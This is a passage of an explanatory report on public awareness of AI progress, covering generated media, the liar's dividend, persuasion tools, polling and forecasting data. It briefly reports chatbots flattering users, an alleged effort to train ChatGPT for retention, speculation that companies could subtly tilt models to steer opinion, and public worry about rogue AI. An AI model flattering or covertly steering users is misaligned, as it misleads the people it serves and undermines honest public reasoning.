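Generated clips displace news only if they are more appealing than the best entertainment that was already available. Making more clips helps, but only modestly. If the appeal of clips follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. That improvement would push down only the news reports that were already close to the top. Tailoring clips to the viewer could do more. A system that made videos for one viewer, and learned from that viewer's reactions, would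 raise the appeal of the average clip as well as the number of attempts.

### Doubt

Doubt affects people who do see the evidence. Suppose a rumor spreads that the head of an AI company has told staff that the company has lost control of a model. Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that the rumor is true. If it is, there is a 50% chance that a genuine video of the meeting gets out. Somebody may also post a fake video, which is equally likely whether the rumor is true or false. How much should a video change her mind?

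Suppose there are 1,000 rumors like this one, of which 200 are true, and genuine videos come out for 100 of the true ones. If fakes appear for 1% of the rumors without a genuine video, they add one video among the other 100 true rumors and eight among the 800 false ones. If fakes appear for 20%, they add 20 videos among the true rumors and 160 among the false ones.

| | Fakes appear 1% of the time | Fakes appear 20% of the time |
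|---|---|---|
| True rumors with a video | 101 | 120 |
| False rumors with a video | 8 | 160 |
| Chance that a rumor with a video is true | 101 ÷ 109 = 93% | 120 ÷ 280 = 43% |

The video nearly proves the rumor when fakes are rare. When they are common, it roughly doubles the rumor's chances, but Ruth should still think the rumor is more likely false than true. Her doubt is reasonable, because the same genuine recording is weaker evidence when so many false rumors also come with a video.

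Her beliefs go wrong when she misjudges how common fakes are. She will believe too much if she thinks they appear 1% of the time and the truth is 20%. If she thinks 20% and the truth is 1%, she will put the chance at 43% when it should be 93%, and a dishonest executive can take advantage of that by saying the video is AI, without having to produce anything. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called this advantage the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake.

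Warning the public about AI-generated videos protects people from fakes, but it can also make them more likely to believe someone who falsely claims that a real video is fake. The law offers little help against such claims, because the remedies that Chesney and Citron discuss, such as defamation suits and criminal charges for impersonation, mostly target people who make or spread fakes.

The liar's dividend is also older than generative AI. In *Misinformation reloaded* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a dispute the *New York Times* covered in 2017. They think a denial succeeds mainly because listeners already trust the speaker or share the speaker's politics, and much less because of the quality of the available technology. Experiments have since tested this.

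A trustworthy source can undo much of the damage. Suppose a news organization checks videos before it publishes them, accepts the genuine ones and catches 19 out of every 20 fakes. Even if fakes appear 20% of the time, they would get past its staff only 1% of the time, so a video on its website would again justify about 93% confidence. Common fakes would then mostly harm people who get their videos straight from a feed or who don't trust any news organization.

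Much of the evidence about AI progress doesn't depend on recordings. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and anyone with $20 can try GPT-6.2 Astra. Doubt is a bigger threat to evidence of accidents, leaks and misconduct, which outsiders often can't reproduce. These are also what a worried public would most need to hear about.

### Direction

Direction, unlike displacement and doubt, requires someone who wants to change what people think. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, described software that tests which messages work on which people, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots that argue for a cause, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than outright fake news. A feed could keep its users ignorant of AI accidents by omitting them, without showing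 anything false.

He expected such tools to improve slowly, partly offset by better defenses, and to cause a modest decline in how well societies reason rather than drive the world insane. But he thought small advantages were worth worrying about, and gave the example of a message that spreads 10% better than its rivals. Over 20 rounds of sharing, that advantage compounds to nearly seven times as many copies, if nothing else gets in the way. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One of his reasons was that a society that reasons badly is also worse at noticing and solving problems with AI.

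His story "What 2026 Looks Like", written in August 2021, was more dramatic. In it, companies and governments train large models for propaganda from 2024 on, using people's reactions to each message as the training signal. By 2026 the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt the opinions promoted there, without feeling pushed.

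Kokotajlo reviewed the story's predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen AI agents and huge numbers of chatbot users, but on propaganda he said he "basically missed this". He had expected technology companies to keep using moderation to favor the left, and conservatives to build their own internet in response. Instead, some companies moved toward Trump and others tried to look neutral. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some users left for Bluesky, but many people on the left stayed.

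Another reason, Collier suggested, is that giving a model unusual political views has turned out to be hard. Models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give fairly similar answers to many controversial questions, apparently because they learn from similar text. Attempts to change this in Grok, Musk's chatbot, had only limited success. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders would notice only crude attempts, and that a competent company would give its model a very slight tilt. He didn't think any company was doing so, because no employee had come forward and because a company would need some way to measure whether it had changed each user's mind. But he said he had "huge error bars", and that the effect could be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing.

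His forecast was wrong about visible propaganda, but the evidence against subtle influence is much weaker. This is unsatisfying, because almost no evidence could refute a theory of undetectable influence. A leaked instruction to engineers, or a change in users' opinions after a company altered its ranking, would be a better reason to believe the theory than the lack of visible propaganda.

Some platforms would have a motive to steer opinion about AI. Google owns YouTube and makes the Gemini models, Meta runs Facebook and Instagram and trains its own models, and X has the same owner as Grok. Any of them could halve the ranking scores of posts about AI accidents, and Ruth would have no way of knowing what she had missed. Means and motive don't show that a company has done this, but they give outsiders a reason to want access to data on how feeds treat AI.

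*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that AI companions, tutors and therapists could have a large effect on people's views without being unusually persuasive, because friends and partners change people's views more than strangers' messages do. Such relationships with AI would take years to become common enough to have this effect. If AI changes the world within two or three years, their influence would mostly come too late to affect how people respond.

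### Whether AI could improve public reasoning

The same technology could help people understand what is happening. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use "epistemic disruption" for the effects of advanced AI on how people reason, alone and together. They expect those effects to be positive overall. AI could check claims as soon as they spread, as volunteers already do when they add context to misleading posts through X's Community Notes. It could also make forecasts and build a public track record of accuracy. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, now a very old model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. They also assume that users will prefer honest models and that competition will therefore push companies to make them.

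They also warn that people who know AI can argue well for anything may stop listening to arguments, including good ones. They suggest the biggest risk of this kind may be that AI research uncovers important truths and society ignores them out of habit or self-interest.

Pessimists reply that these remedies need more stability than people would have. Community Notes works because users who disagree about a claim still mostly agree on what would count as evidence. Forecasters need time to earn trust, and they would have little of it if a century of discoveries arrived in ten years. Users also may not choose honesty, since many already prefer posts that confirm what they think, and chatbots are known to flatter users. On this view, the way people decide what is true would probably break down. Some would accept whatever an AI tells them, others would reject all of it, and most would go back and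 forth.

The reply is largely speculation about a world changing much faster than today's, and "collapse" seems too strong a word for anything that has happened so far. But its point about flattery already applies. Kokotajlo told Collier that someone at OpenAI believed the company's product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them upgrades. This account is secondhand, but the incentive it describes is an ordinary commercial one.

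Whether users reward honesty probably depends on whether mistakes harm them personally. If a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong, the user suffers for it, so she has good reason to want an accurate chatbot. If it gives her a soothing but false account of AI risk, she loses almost nothing, because her vote or letter to a legislator is very unlikely to decide anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument from competition is therefore much stronger for medical and household questions than for public ones such as AI risk.

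### The case that these fears are overblown

The best-known skeptical argument concerns demand for misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that misinformation was already plentiful and free before generative AI, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small, very active group accounted for most of the consumption, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. These people could already find as much as they wanted. Everyone else wasn't looking for it, and a larger supply doesn't give them more time to consume it.

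They also argue that better fakes wouldn't change much. Propagandists could already improve their material with Photoshop, but they often use a cropped picture or a real one taken out of context instead. AI can also help honest journalists. The researchers calculate that, because people see much more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misinformation gained the advantage. Simon and Altay reach the same conclusion about voting in *Generative AI and elections*.

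The skeptics' argument is a good reply to the fear that fakes will deceive most people, but a less complete reply to fears about direction. They argue that reaching people is harder than making content. That is true for a propagandist with no audience, but a company that runs a feed already has one. They also wrote in 2023 that language models held no direct information about their users, which limited how well the models could tailor a message. That limit has weakened because chatbots can now remember earlier conversations. The skeptics also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive news media.

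The demand argument works quite differently against displacement. If people mostly get what they want, and half of Prior's respondents were indifferent to news, then many will get less news whenever something more enjoyable is available. The skeptics' premise explains both why Ruth doesn't fall for false stories about AI and why she doesn't read true ones. But it also implies that generated media is mostly not to blame, because the preference for dogs over mathematics was already there.

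*The Future Is Weird* argues that demand isn't fixed, because successful content turns its viewers into people who want more of it. If that is right, people's current indifference to news comes partly from what their feeds have already shown them, and a richer supply of entertainment will deepen it over the years. Prior's study can't settle this, because he measured people's tastes once and then followed what they learned. Testing the claim would require tracking the tastes of people with different feeds for several years.

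### What a synthetic video teaches

Viewers can also learn about AI from a generated video. If Ruth knows that a computer made the dog and the bus, and remembers how bad such clips looked in 2023, she has seen evidence of progress without reading any news. Much like television viewers who saw the evening news in 1975, she sat down to be entertained and watched what came on. Generated media could therefore bring back some of the accidental learning that Prior thought cable had taken away.

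Generated media can show viewers how far AI has advanced only if they recognize it as generated. Viewers who take a flawless fake for real footage learn nothing about AI from it, and those who see a clumsy one conclude that AI is still clumsy, even if its maker used a cheap, outdated model. A label would help in both cases, particularly if it named the model and its release date. Viewers may learn most from a clip that fools them completely if someone then tells them it was generated.

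Even then, she would mainly learn about video. She might be more careful when a relative phones in tears to ask for money, since a system that can fake a video of a bus can presumably fake a voice. But she wouldn't learn whether AI can now prove theorems, break into a hospital's network or speed up its own development.

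## What surveys show the public knows about AI

Pollsters ask people what they have heard about AI, what they think it can do and what worries them. Most of the detailed polls come from the United States. Most also predate the autumn of 2026, so they measure beliefs about models weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Nearly everyone has heard of AI

Since 2022, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, has asked US adults whether they have heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about AI. Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that in 2025, 95% had heard at least a little and 47% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. When Pew asked 5,119 adults again in February 2026, the figures were 96% and 48%, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share who had heard a lot rose by only one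 point, after rising by an average of seven points a year from 2022 to 2025. Pew had also dropped a short preamble from the question, which may explain part of the slowdown.

Young people account for much of the earlier growth. According to Pew Research Center, a third of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI in 2022, and 62% had in 2025. Among people 65 and older, the share rose from about 19% to 32%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 14 points to 30. Tichenor and colleagues hypothesized a similar widening, but by education and social status rather than age. Awareness also differed by education in 2025, when 60% of people with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot, compared with 38% of those with a high school diploma or less.

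The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, in which 78% had heard at least "a moderate amount" about AI. This is compatible with Pew's 48% because the two surveys offered different answer options. In Pew's survey, someone who has heard a moderate amount has to choose between "a lot" and "a little".

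Pew also asked which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that about three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 7% named images and videos. If feeds had taught most people to see AI mainly as a way to make silly pictures, more than 7% would probably have thought of pictures first. This is only weak evidence against the worry about generated media, since someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still have formed a low opinion of AI from generated videos.

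### What "a lot" means

Survey respondents may mean different things when they say they have heard "a lot" about AI. A programmer who reads METR's reports may answer "a little" because she is aware of how much she has missed, while a dental receptionist may answer "a lot" because patients keep bringing AI up.

*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduces a test of AI knowledge, reviews earlier work and reports that people's ratings of their own knowledge are often uncorrelated or only weakly correlated with their test scores. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes a misalignment between the two. For example, suppose that half of all people say they know a lot, half pass a test, and the correlation between the two is 0.2. Then 40% of everyone else would pass, compared with 60% of those who say they know a lot, so a pollster who treated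 that answer as proof of knowledge would be wrong about 40% of the people who gave it.

Some people underestimate their knowledge of AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarizes a 2020 Australian survey in which most people had an adequate working understanding of AI even when they described themselves as lacking knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of the available measures, allows that respondents may be overconfident, underconfident or about right. It defends the use of self-reports for subjective things such as confidence. Pew's finding that 18% of American adults said they were extremely or very confident in using chatbots is good evidence of their confidence but poor evidence of their skill.

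Trends in self-reports are somewhat more reliable than the figures for any single year, because differences in what people mean by "a lot" cancel out if each person's meaning stays the same. That meaning may have changed, however. Someone who could name only one chatbot knew more than most of her friends in early 2023 but less than many of them by 2026. If people judge themselves against their friends, the share who say they have heard "a lot" could level off while actual knowledge kept growing.

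### Use and the sense of speed

*Americans and AI 2026*, the main report on Pew's February 2026 survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, reports that 49% of American adults said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in 2024. Some 24% used them daily. ChatGPT was by far the most common, at 44%, while only 6% used Claude, the model that had amazed Clark.

Annenberg's survey overlapped with Pew's, and 67% of its respondents reported using AI at least a few times in the past month. That is higher than the share of Pew's respondents who had ever used a chatbot, but "AI" covers more than chatbots. In Pew's survey, 60% read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Ruth could honestly put herself in any of these groups, depending on which question a pollster asked and whether she had noticed the small label above her search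 results.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The other 16% weren't sure. In a Quinnipiac University poll the following month, 51% said AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

Neither question measures how fast people think AI is moving. People who answer "too quickly" are objecting to the speed, and someone can believe that self-checkout machines are spreading too quickly without thinking that they are spreading fast. "Faster than expected" depends on what a person expected, which for many people was probably not much. Still, a public that believed AI had stalled would be very unlikely to give these answers, so they are the simplest evidence against the idea that most people see nothing happening. But a person could give both answers without knowing that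 a model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

### What people think AI can do now

What people know about AI's capabilities is harder to poll because the question needs a right answer. Anthropic (2026) came fairly close to asking such a question in the first wave of its Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that YouGov ran in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 14 workplace tasks and rated how well "an AI tool or application could perform this task today" on a five-point scale. Three of the five points counted as "as good or better" than a human. By that count, the share who thought AI was at least as good as people ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research.

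These high ratings suggest that the public has noticed AI progress, though some of them may be too high. Respondents could take "research" to mean anything from looking up hotel prices to running a clinical trial, and whether AI was as good as a person at it in late 2025 depends on which they meant. The survey also reached only internet users, and Americans who are never online are presumably among the least familiar with AI.

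People also know that AI makes mistakes. In May 2025, 70% of 1,503 American respondents said that generative AI does so at least sometimes, according to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). That belief is still correct, but it could easily mislead someone about progress. A person who remembers that chatbots make mistakes may not learn that they can now get much harder things right than before.

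Some pollsters have instead asked people how they think AI works. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and released the full data. A writer on education reanalyzed it in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) to find out what people outside the AI "bubble" understand about the technology. Knowing how AI works is different from knowing what it can do. Someone who knows that a language model predicts the next word may conclude that it could never prove a theorem, while someone who imagines that it looks up answers in a giant database may have a good sense of which jobs it does well.

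The public seems to know less about the AI industry. In June 2026, 33% of respondents weren't sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. That figure is useful partly because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. Without that option, many of these people would have picked a country and appeared to know the answer.

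### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The most direct test of the perception gap came from Anthropic in October 2026. For *The AI Expectations Gap*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults between August 11 and 23, and Anthropic surveyed its own staff between August 9 and 12 and received 1,334 responses, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The two groups disagreed enormously about what would come next but mostly agreed about what AI can do now, although they should disagree about that too if most people are unaware of its abilities. About a quarter of each group thought that a current system could plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

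| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already plan, run and publish a study like a professional | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will carry out research on its own by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of respondents' own work AI could do by 2030 (workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of respondents' own work by 2030 (workers only) | 5% | over half |

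The public and the staff seem to have similar views of what AI can do now but very different expectations of how it will progress. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the claim, that people don't worry about AI because they don't know what it can do. As TecnoAndroid points out, if privileged access to models explained the difference in expectations, it should also have affected answers about the present. The gap in understanding of current AI that Karpathy describes hardly shows up in those answers either.

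However, the result is weaker than it looks, because two groups can give the same average answer without knowing the same things. For example, if 40 of 100 members of the public have no idea whether AI can run a scientific study and guess at random, about 20 of them will say yes. If five of the other 60, who have thought about it, also say yes, the total is about 25. A group of 100 experts who all answered carefully could give the same total. Overestimates of AI's abilities can also cancel out underestimates in the average.

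Guessing is a less convincing explanation if the two groups agree on many tasks, because random answers would pull every result toward 50%, whether the task was easy or hard. TecnoAndroid describes the views as close across the questions about today's AI, especially on complex tasks. But this question can't show that outsiders know the right answer, because Anthropic's staff, who work with the same models, split about one to three on whether AI could already do the job. Either a quarter or three quarters of them were wrong, unless they disagreed about what counts as a professional standard.

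Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it let them finish a suitable task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% at Anthropic. Anthropic staff have larger budgets for AI tools and can often try unreleased models, while more of the general workforce does manual or service jobs, as the Chinese news site IT之家 noted in *Anthropic 内部调查*. So a nurse and an Anthropic engineer might agree on what AI can do, even if only the engineer has used it to finish a week's work in a morning.

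Among the public too, people with more experience of AI tend to expect more from it. Respondents considered eight tasks, from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Even if using AI caused the entire 28-point gap between the two groups of Americans, that would be less than half of the 68-point gap between those who had never tried AI and Anthropic's staff. Clark's point about first-hand experience may be right, but something else must also contribute to the difference between Anthropic's staff and the public.

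Money may bias Anthropic's staff, since the value of the company, and of any shares they hold, depends largely on what investors think AI will be able to do. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply for a job there, and colleagues tend to share opinions. TecnoAndroid interprets the 91% as a measure of conviction and company culture, not as evidence that the forecast is accurate. That seems right, although the staff may also have relevant knowledge and could be correct despite any bias. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, argued that the company was about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI, so what happens inside it could be a preview of what happens elsewhere.

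The "never" answers are the best evidence of a blind spot. Between 19% and 40% of American adults, depending on the task, thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of the staff. Some of these answers may reflect a belief about what machines are rather than a guess about the technology. In a mostly European survey in 2025, Loakman and Lin found that 74% of 212 members of the public firmly believed that AI models can't be creative, compared with 32% of 76 people who work in AI. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so neither group represents its population. Someone who firmly believes this might say AI will never make a Nobel-level discovery, even after reading about an AI's new proof, because they think the machine only rearranged other people's ideas.

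Expectations can change within a month. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about the Nobel-level discovery again in September, 44% expected it by 2030, up from 39% in August, NDTV reported. Chance alone would rarely produce a five-point change in samples that large.

Anthropic also fed people's answers into an economic model. The median American's beliefs implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. The economy grew by 2.2% the previous year, so by this method even ordinary Americans expected historically fast growth, though they may not have realized it. When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median answer for the five years to 2030 was about 2.4% a year. Most people have never worked out what their beliefs about AI would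 mean for national income, so a forecast modeled from those beliefs can be more than twice the one they would give themselves.

### Experts and superforecasters

The public can also be compared with groups other than Anthropic's staff. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, regularly surveys members of the public, outside AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Many of the experts are academics, economists and policy researchers with less of a stake in any one company.

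For its April and May 2026 survey, the institute used METR's measure of how long a software task an AI model can complete. The length of the task is the time a human expert would need, and the model has to succeed 80% of the time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. These are the median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*:

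| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI manages 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public's forecast for the end of 2026 nearly matched the experts', but the public expected AI to reach 8-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did. The public's median answers imply that the length of task AI can complete would double from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, and that each later doubling would take more than seven years. The superforecasters expected later doublings to take a bit over a year. This comparison is rough because the two medians needn't belong to the same people. Anthropic also found that people have a fair idea of where AI is now and expect progress to slow down.

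All three groups underestimated progress in the first few weeks. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Mythos with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was close to the experts'.

Experts also changed their minds more. The institute asked people to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. People who answered both in mid-2025 and in spring 2026 gave these averages:

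- Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06.
- Superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89.
- The public moved from 7.18 to 7.25.

The gap between the superforecasters and the public doubled to 0.64 points because the superforecasters responded to nine months of news and the public mostly didn't. This is probably the clearest evidence in these surveys that the public is slow to take in AI progress.

Outside experts, however, expect much slower progress than Anthropic's staff do. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, put the date at 2050. Superforecasters put it at 2047. Compared with these forecasts, an American who thinks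 AI will do 28% of her job by 2030 doesn't seem especially out of touch.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked several groups to divide 100% among three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of day-long freelance programming jobs, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The public gave the rapid scenario 18.1% on average, more than economists (14.0%) or superforecasters (12.6%).

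The public may have given rapid progress a higher average probability than the superforecasters did because ordinary people take it more seriously, or because some respondents had no idea. Someone with no idea would probably put about a third on each scenario, which raises the average for the least likely one. If a quarter of the public had done this and the rest had answered exactly like the superforecasters, the public's averages would have been 42% for slow, 40% for moderate and 18% for rapid progress. The actual averages were 41%, 41% and 18%, so ignorance in a quarter of the sample could account for the difference. The respondents were also not typical members of the public, since they had spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

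A post called *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticized a similar question on the institute's expert panel for giving respondents only three options. A person who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose it, which makes skeptics hard to identify in the results.

Experts have also underestimated AI, at least in mathematics. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached it in July 2025. That November, the median expert put a 60% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One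 of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI a year later. This doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but the forecast covered a period of 15 years.

The public seems to expect less from AI than the people who build it do, and about as much as economists do. Progress in mathematics has been faster than the public's expectations would suggest. The developers' forecasts for 2030 can't be checked until then, so surveys can't yet show whether the public is mistaken to expect less.

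### Which harms people worry about

Polls on risk mostly measure worry. Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, but the survey question doesn't identify what they are concerned about.

In Anthropic's Public Record, respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anyone who chose a rating above the lowest counted as worried. Job loss worried the most respondents (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Fewer people were worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminal use, surveillance or terrorism, although every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents.

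That order fits the idea that people know least about the dangers AI researchers find most serious. Anthropic observed that the common fears all had precedents in older technology. Machines have taken jobs before, and social media spread false stories before chatbots were common. No earlier machine has escaped its owners, so Ruth can compare that danger only with films.

But worry is a poor measure of risk awareness. Someone who has read the arguments about losing control of AI and found them unconvincing would count as unworried, while someone who has just watched *The Terminator* might count as worried. Respondents who had never thought about rogue AI could also see it for the first time on the survey's list and mark it. Still, a quarter or more of Americans is a lot of people to be worried about rogue AI, even if mild worry was enough to count.

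If daily users of AI and people with more education both know more about it, then worry about job loss doesn't simply rise or fall with knowledge. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. But the share who worried was nearly ten points higher among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less.

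Asking people to describe risks in particular situations gives a fuller picture of what they know. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) used this approach, and its participants named a wide range of risks, although some earlier research had suggested that many people know only a few. They were less aware of harms that arise while companies develop the systems. A person can therefore be good at using AI, and alert to its mistakes, without having thought about how it is made. For example, someone might worry about a chatbot getting a patient's name wrong but never have heard of a model behaving badly in a company's own tests.

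### Outside the United States

*Generative AI and news report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that the share of people who had ever used a standalone generative AI system such as ChatGPT rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2025, only 34% of Americans told Pew they had used ChatGPT, which again shows how much the results depend on whether a pollster asks about one product or a whole category.

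Americans appear to be more anxious about AI than most. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of them were more concerned than excited about it in June 2025, a larger share than in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Anthropic found a similar division when a version of Claude interviewed more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries. People in Africa and South Asia were twice as likely as Europeans and Americans to say that nothing about AI worried them, according to The Insider's *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude*.

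That doesn't necessarily mean people in poorer countries know less about the dangers. Everyone in the study was using Claude, which only 6% of Americans did, so they had more first-hand experience with AI than most of the American public. People in poorer countries also had different reasons to want AI. Many saw it as a way around a shortage of teachers, expensive schooling or a lack of capital to start a business. Somebody with no teacher can know about the risks of an AI tutor and still think it's worth using. The users' most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), ahead of jobs (22%). However, the study didn't interview people who had stopped using Claude out of fear or distrust.

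Researchers have asked people outside the United States very little about their expectations of AI and its serious risks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published since 2011. More than a quarter covered the United States, about three times as many as covered Germany, the next most studied country. Most of the studies dealt with AI in general or with uses such as healthcare, policing and driverless cars. Almost none dealt with artificial general intelligence, which several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build.

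## How much generated material people see, and what it tells them about AI

The companies that run AI video services rarely publish how many videos they make, so *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total. The researchers recorded 3.3 million public videos from the feed of Sora, OpenAI's video app, over 54 days in early 2026, tracked a counter on another company's homepage, and collected figures disclosed by six more providers. The disclosed figures alone came to about 6.2 billion videos a year, more than half of them from Grok Imagine. Under the researchers' model, the total could be as high as 9.5 billion.

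That is roughly 20 million videos a day, which is small relative to how much people watch. YouTube says Shorts, its short-video feed, averages 200 billion views a day. Even if every generated video were posted there, each would need about 2,000 views on average to make up a fifth of the total, and many are never shared. How many generated videos people see depends mostly on which ones the ranking software picks.

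### Uploads, views and viewing time

AI-generated videos can make up a very different share of the videos on a platform than of the time people spend watching. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos, and 600 of them are generated. Suppose also that the average generated video gets 100 views of 6 seconds each, and the average ordinary video gets 500 views of 12 seconds.

| | Generated | Other | Generated share |
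|---|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Views | 60,000 | 200,000 | 23% |
| Seconds watched | 360,000 | 2,400,000 | 13% |

All three percentages correctly describe the same platform, and a headline could use any of them. The order could reverse if a few generated clips became very popular. Audits of feeds usually count the videos the software shows, a measure closest to the second row. They don't record whether the viewer watched the whole clip or swiped it away after a second.

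### Audits of video feeds

The highest figure for a major video feed comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. For Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, staff opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and scrolled through the first 500 videos. They judged 294 of them, or 59%, to be AI slop, although one of the report's subheadings gives the share as one in three. When Kapwing ran the same test on YouTube Shorts, it counted 104 of the first 500, or 21%, according to The Decoder.

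Kapwing's staff classified videos by eye and gave no error rate. They counted videos with obviously AI-generated visuals, along with low-quality compilations whose scripts and voices were clearly AI-made. This method misses any generated video that the staff mistook for real, and it leaves out generated videos that aren't slop. It could also count a compilation of real footage with AI-generated narration.

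A bigger weakness, which Search Engine Journal noted, is that the 59% comes from a single account, so the 500 videos reflect only what TikTok showed one new user. TikTok starts new users on popular videos and on material chosen for their language and location, so Ruth, who has used the app for years, could see much more slop than that or almost none.

The amount of AI slop people see would depend heavily on their interests, so a toddler could see far more of it than a teenager who follows fashion on the same app. Kapwing checked 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular tags and judged 57.4% of those in the children's category to be slop. The share was 35.0% for science and education, 33.8% for health, 1.6% for fitness and 1.3% for fashion. Under the tag "cartoonkids", 97 of 100 videos were slop.

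Estimates vary widely even within one subject. Researchers who screened more than 1,000 biomedical education videos on YouTube and TikTok identified 57, or 5.3%, as AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal. That is less than a sixth of Kapwing's figure for health videos on TikTok. The two teams searched for different things on different platforms and used different definitions, which could explain the gap. Still, the gap is a good reason not to quote any one of these numbers as the share of social media that is fake.

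The biggest all-slop channels seem to make up a very small part of YouTube. Among 15,000 of the world's most popular YouTube channels, Kapwing found 278 that posted only AI slop and had more than 63 billion views in total, according to the news report *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*. YouTube Shorts gets that many views in under eight hours. The 63 billion leaves out smaller channels and those that post slop only some of the time, so it doesn't measure slop's share of all viewing.

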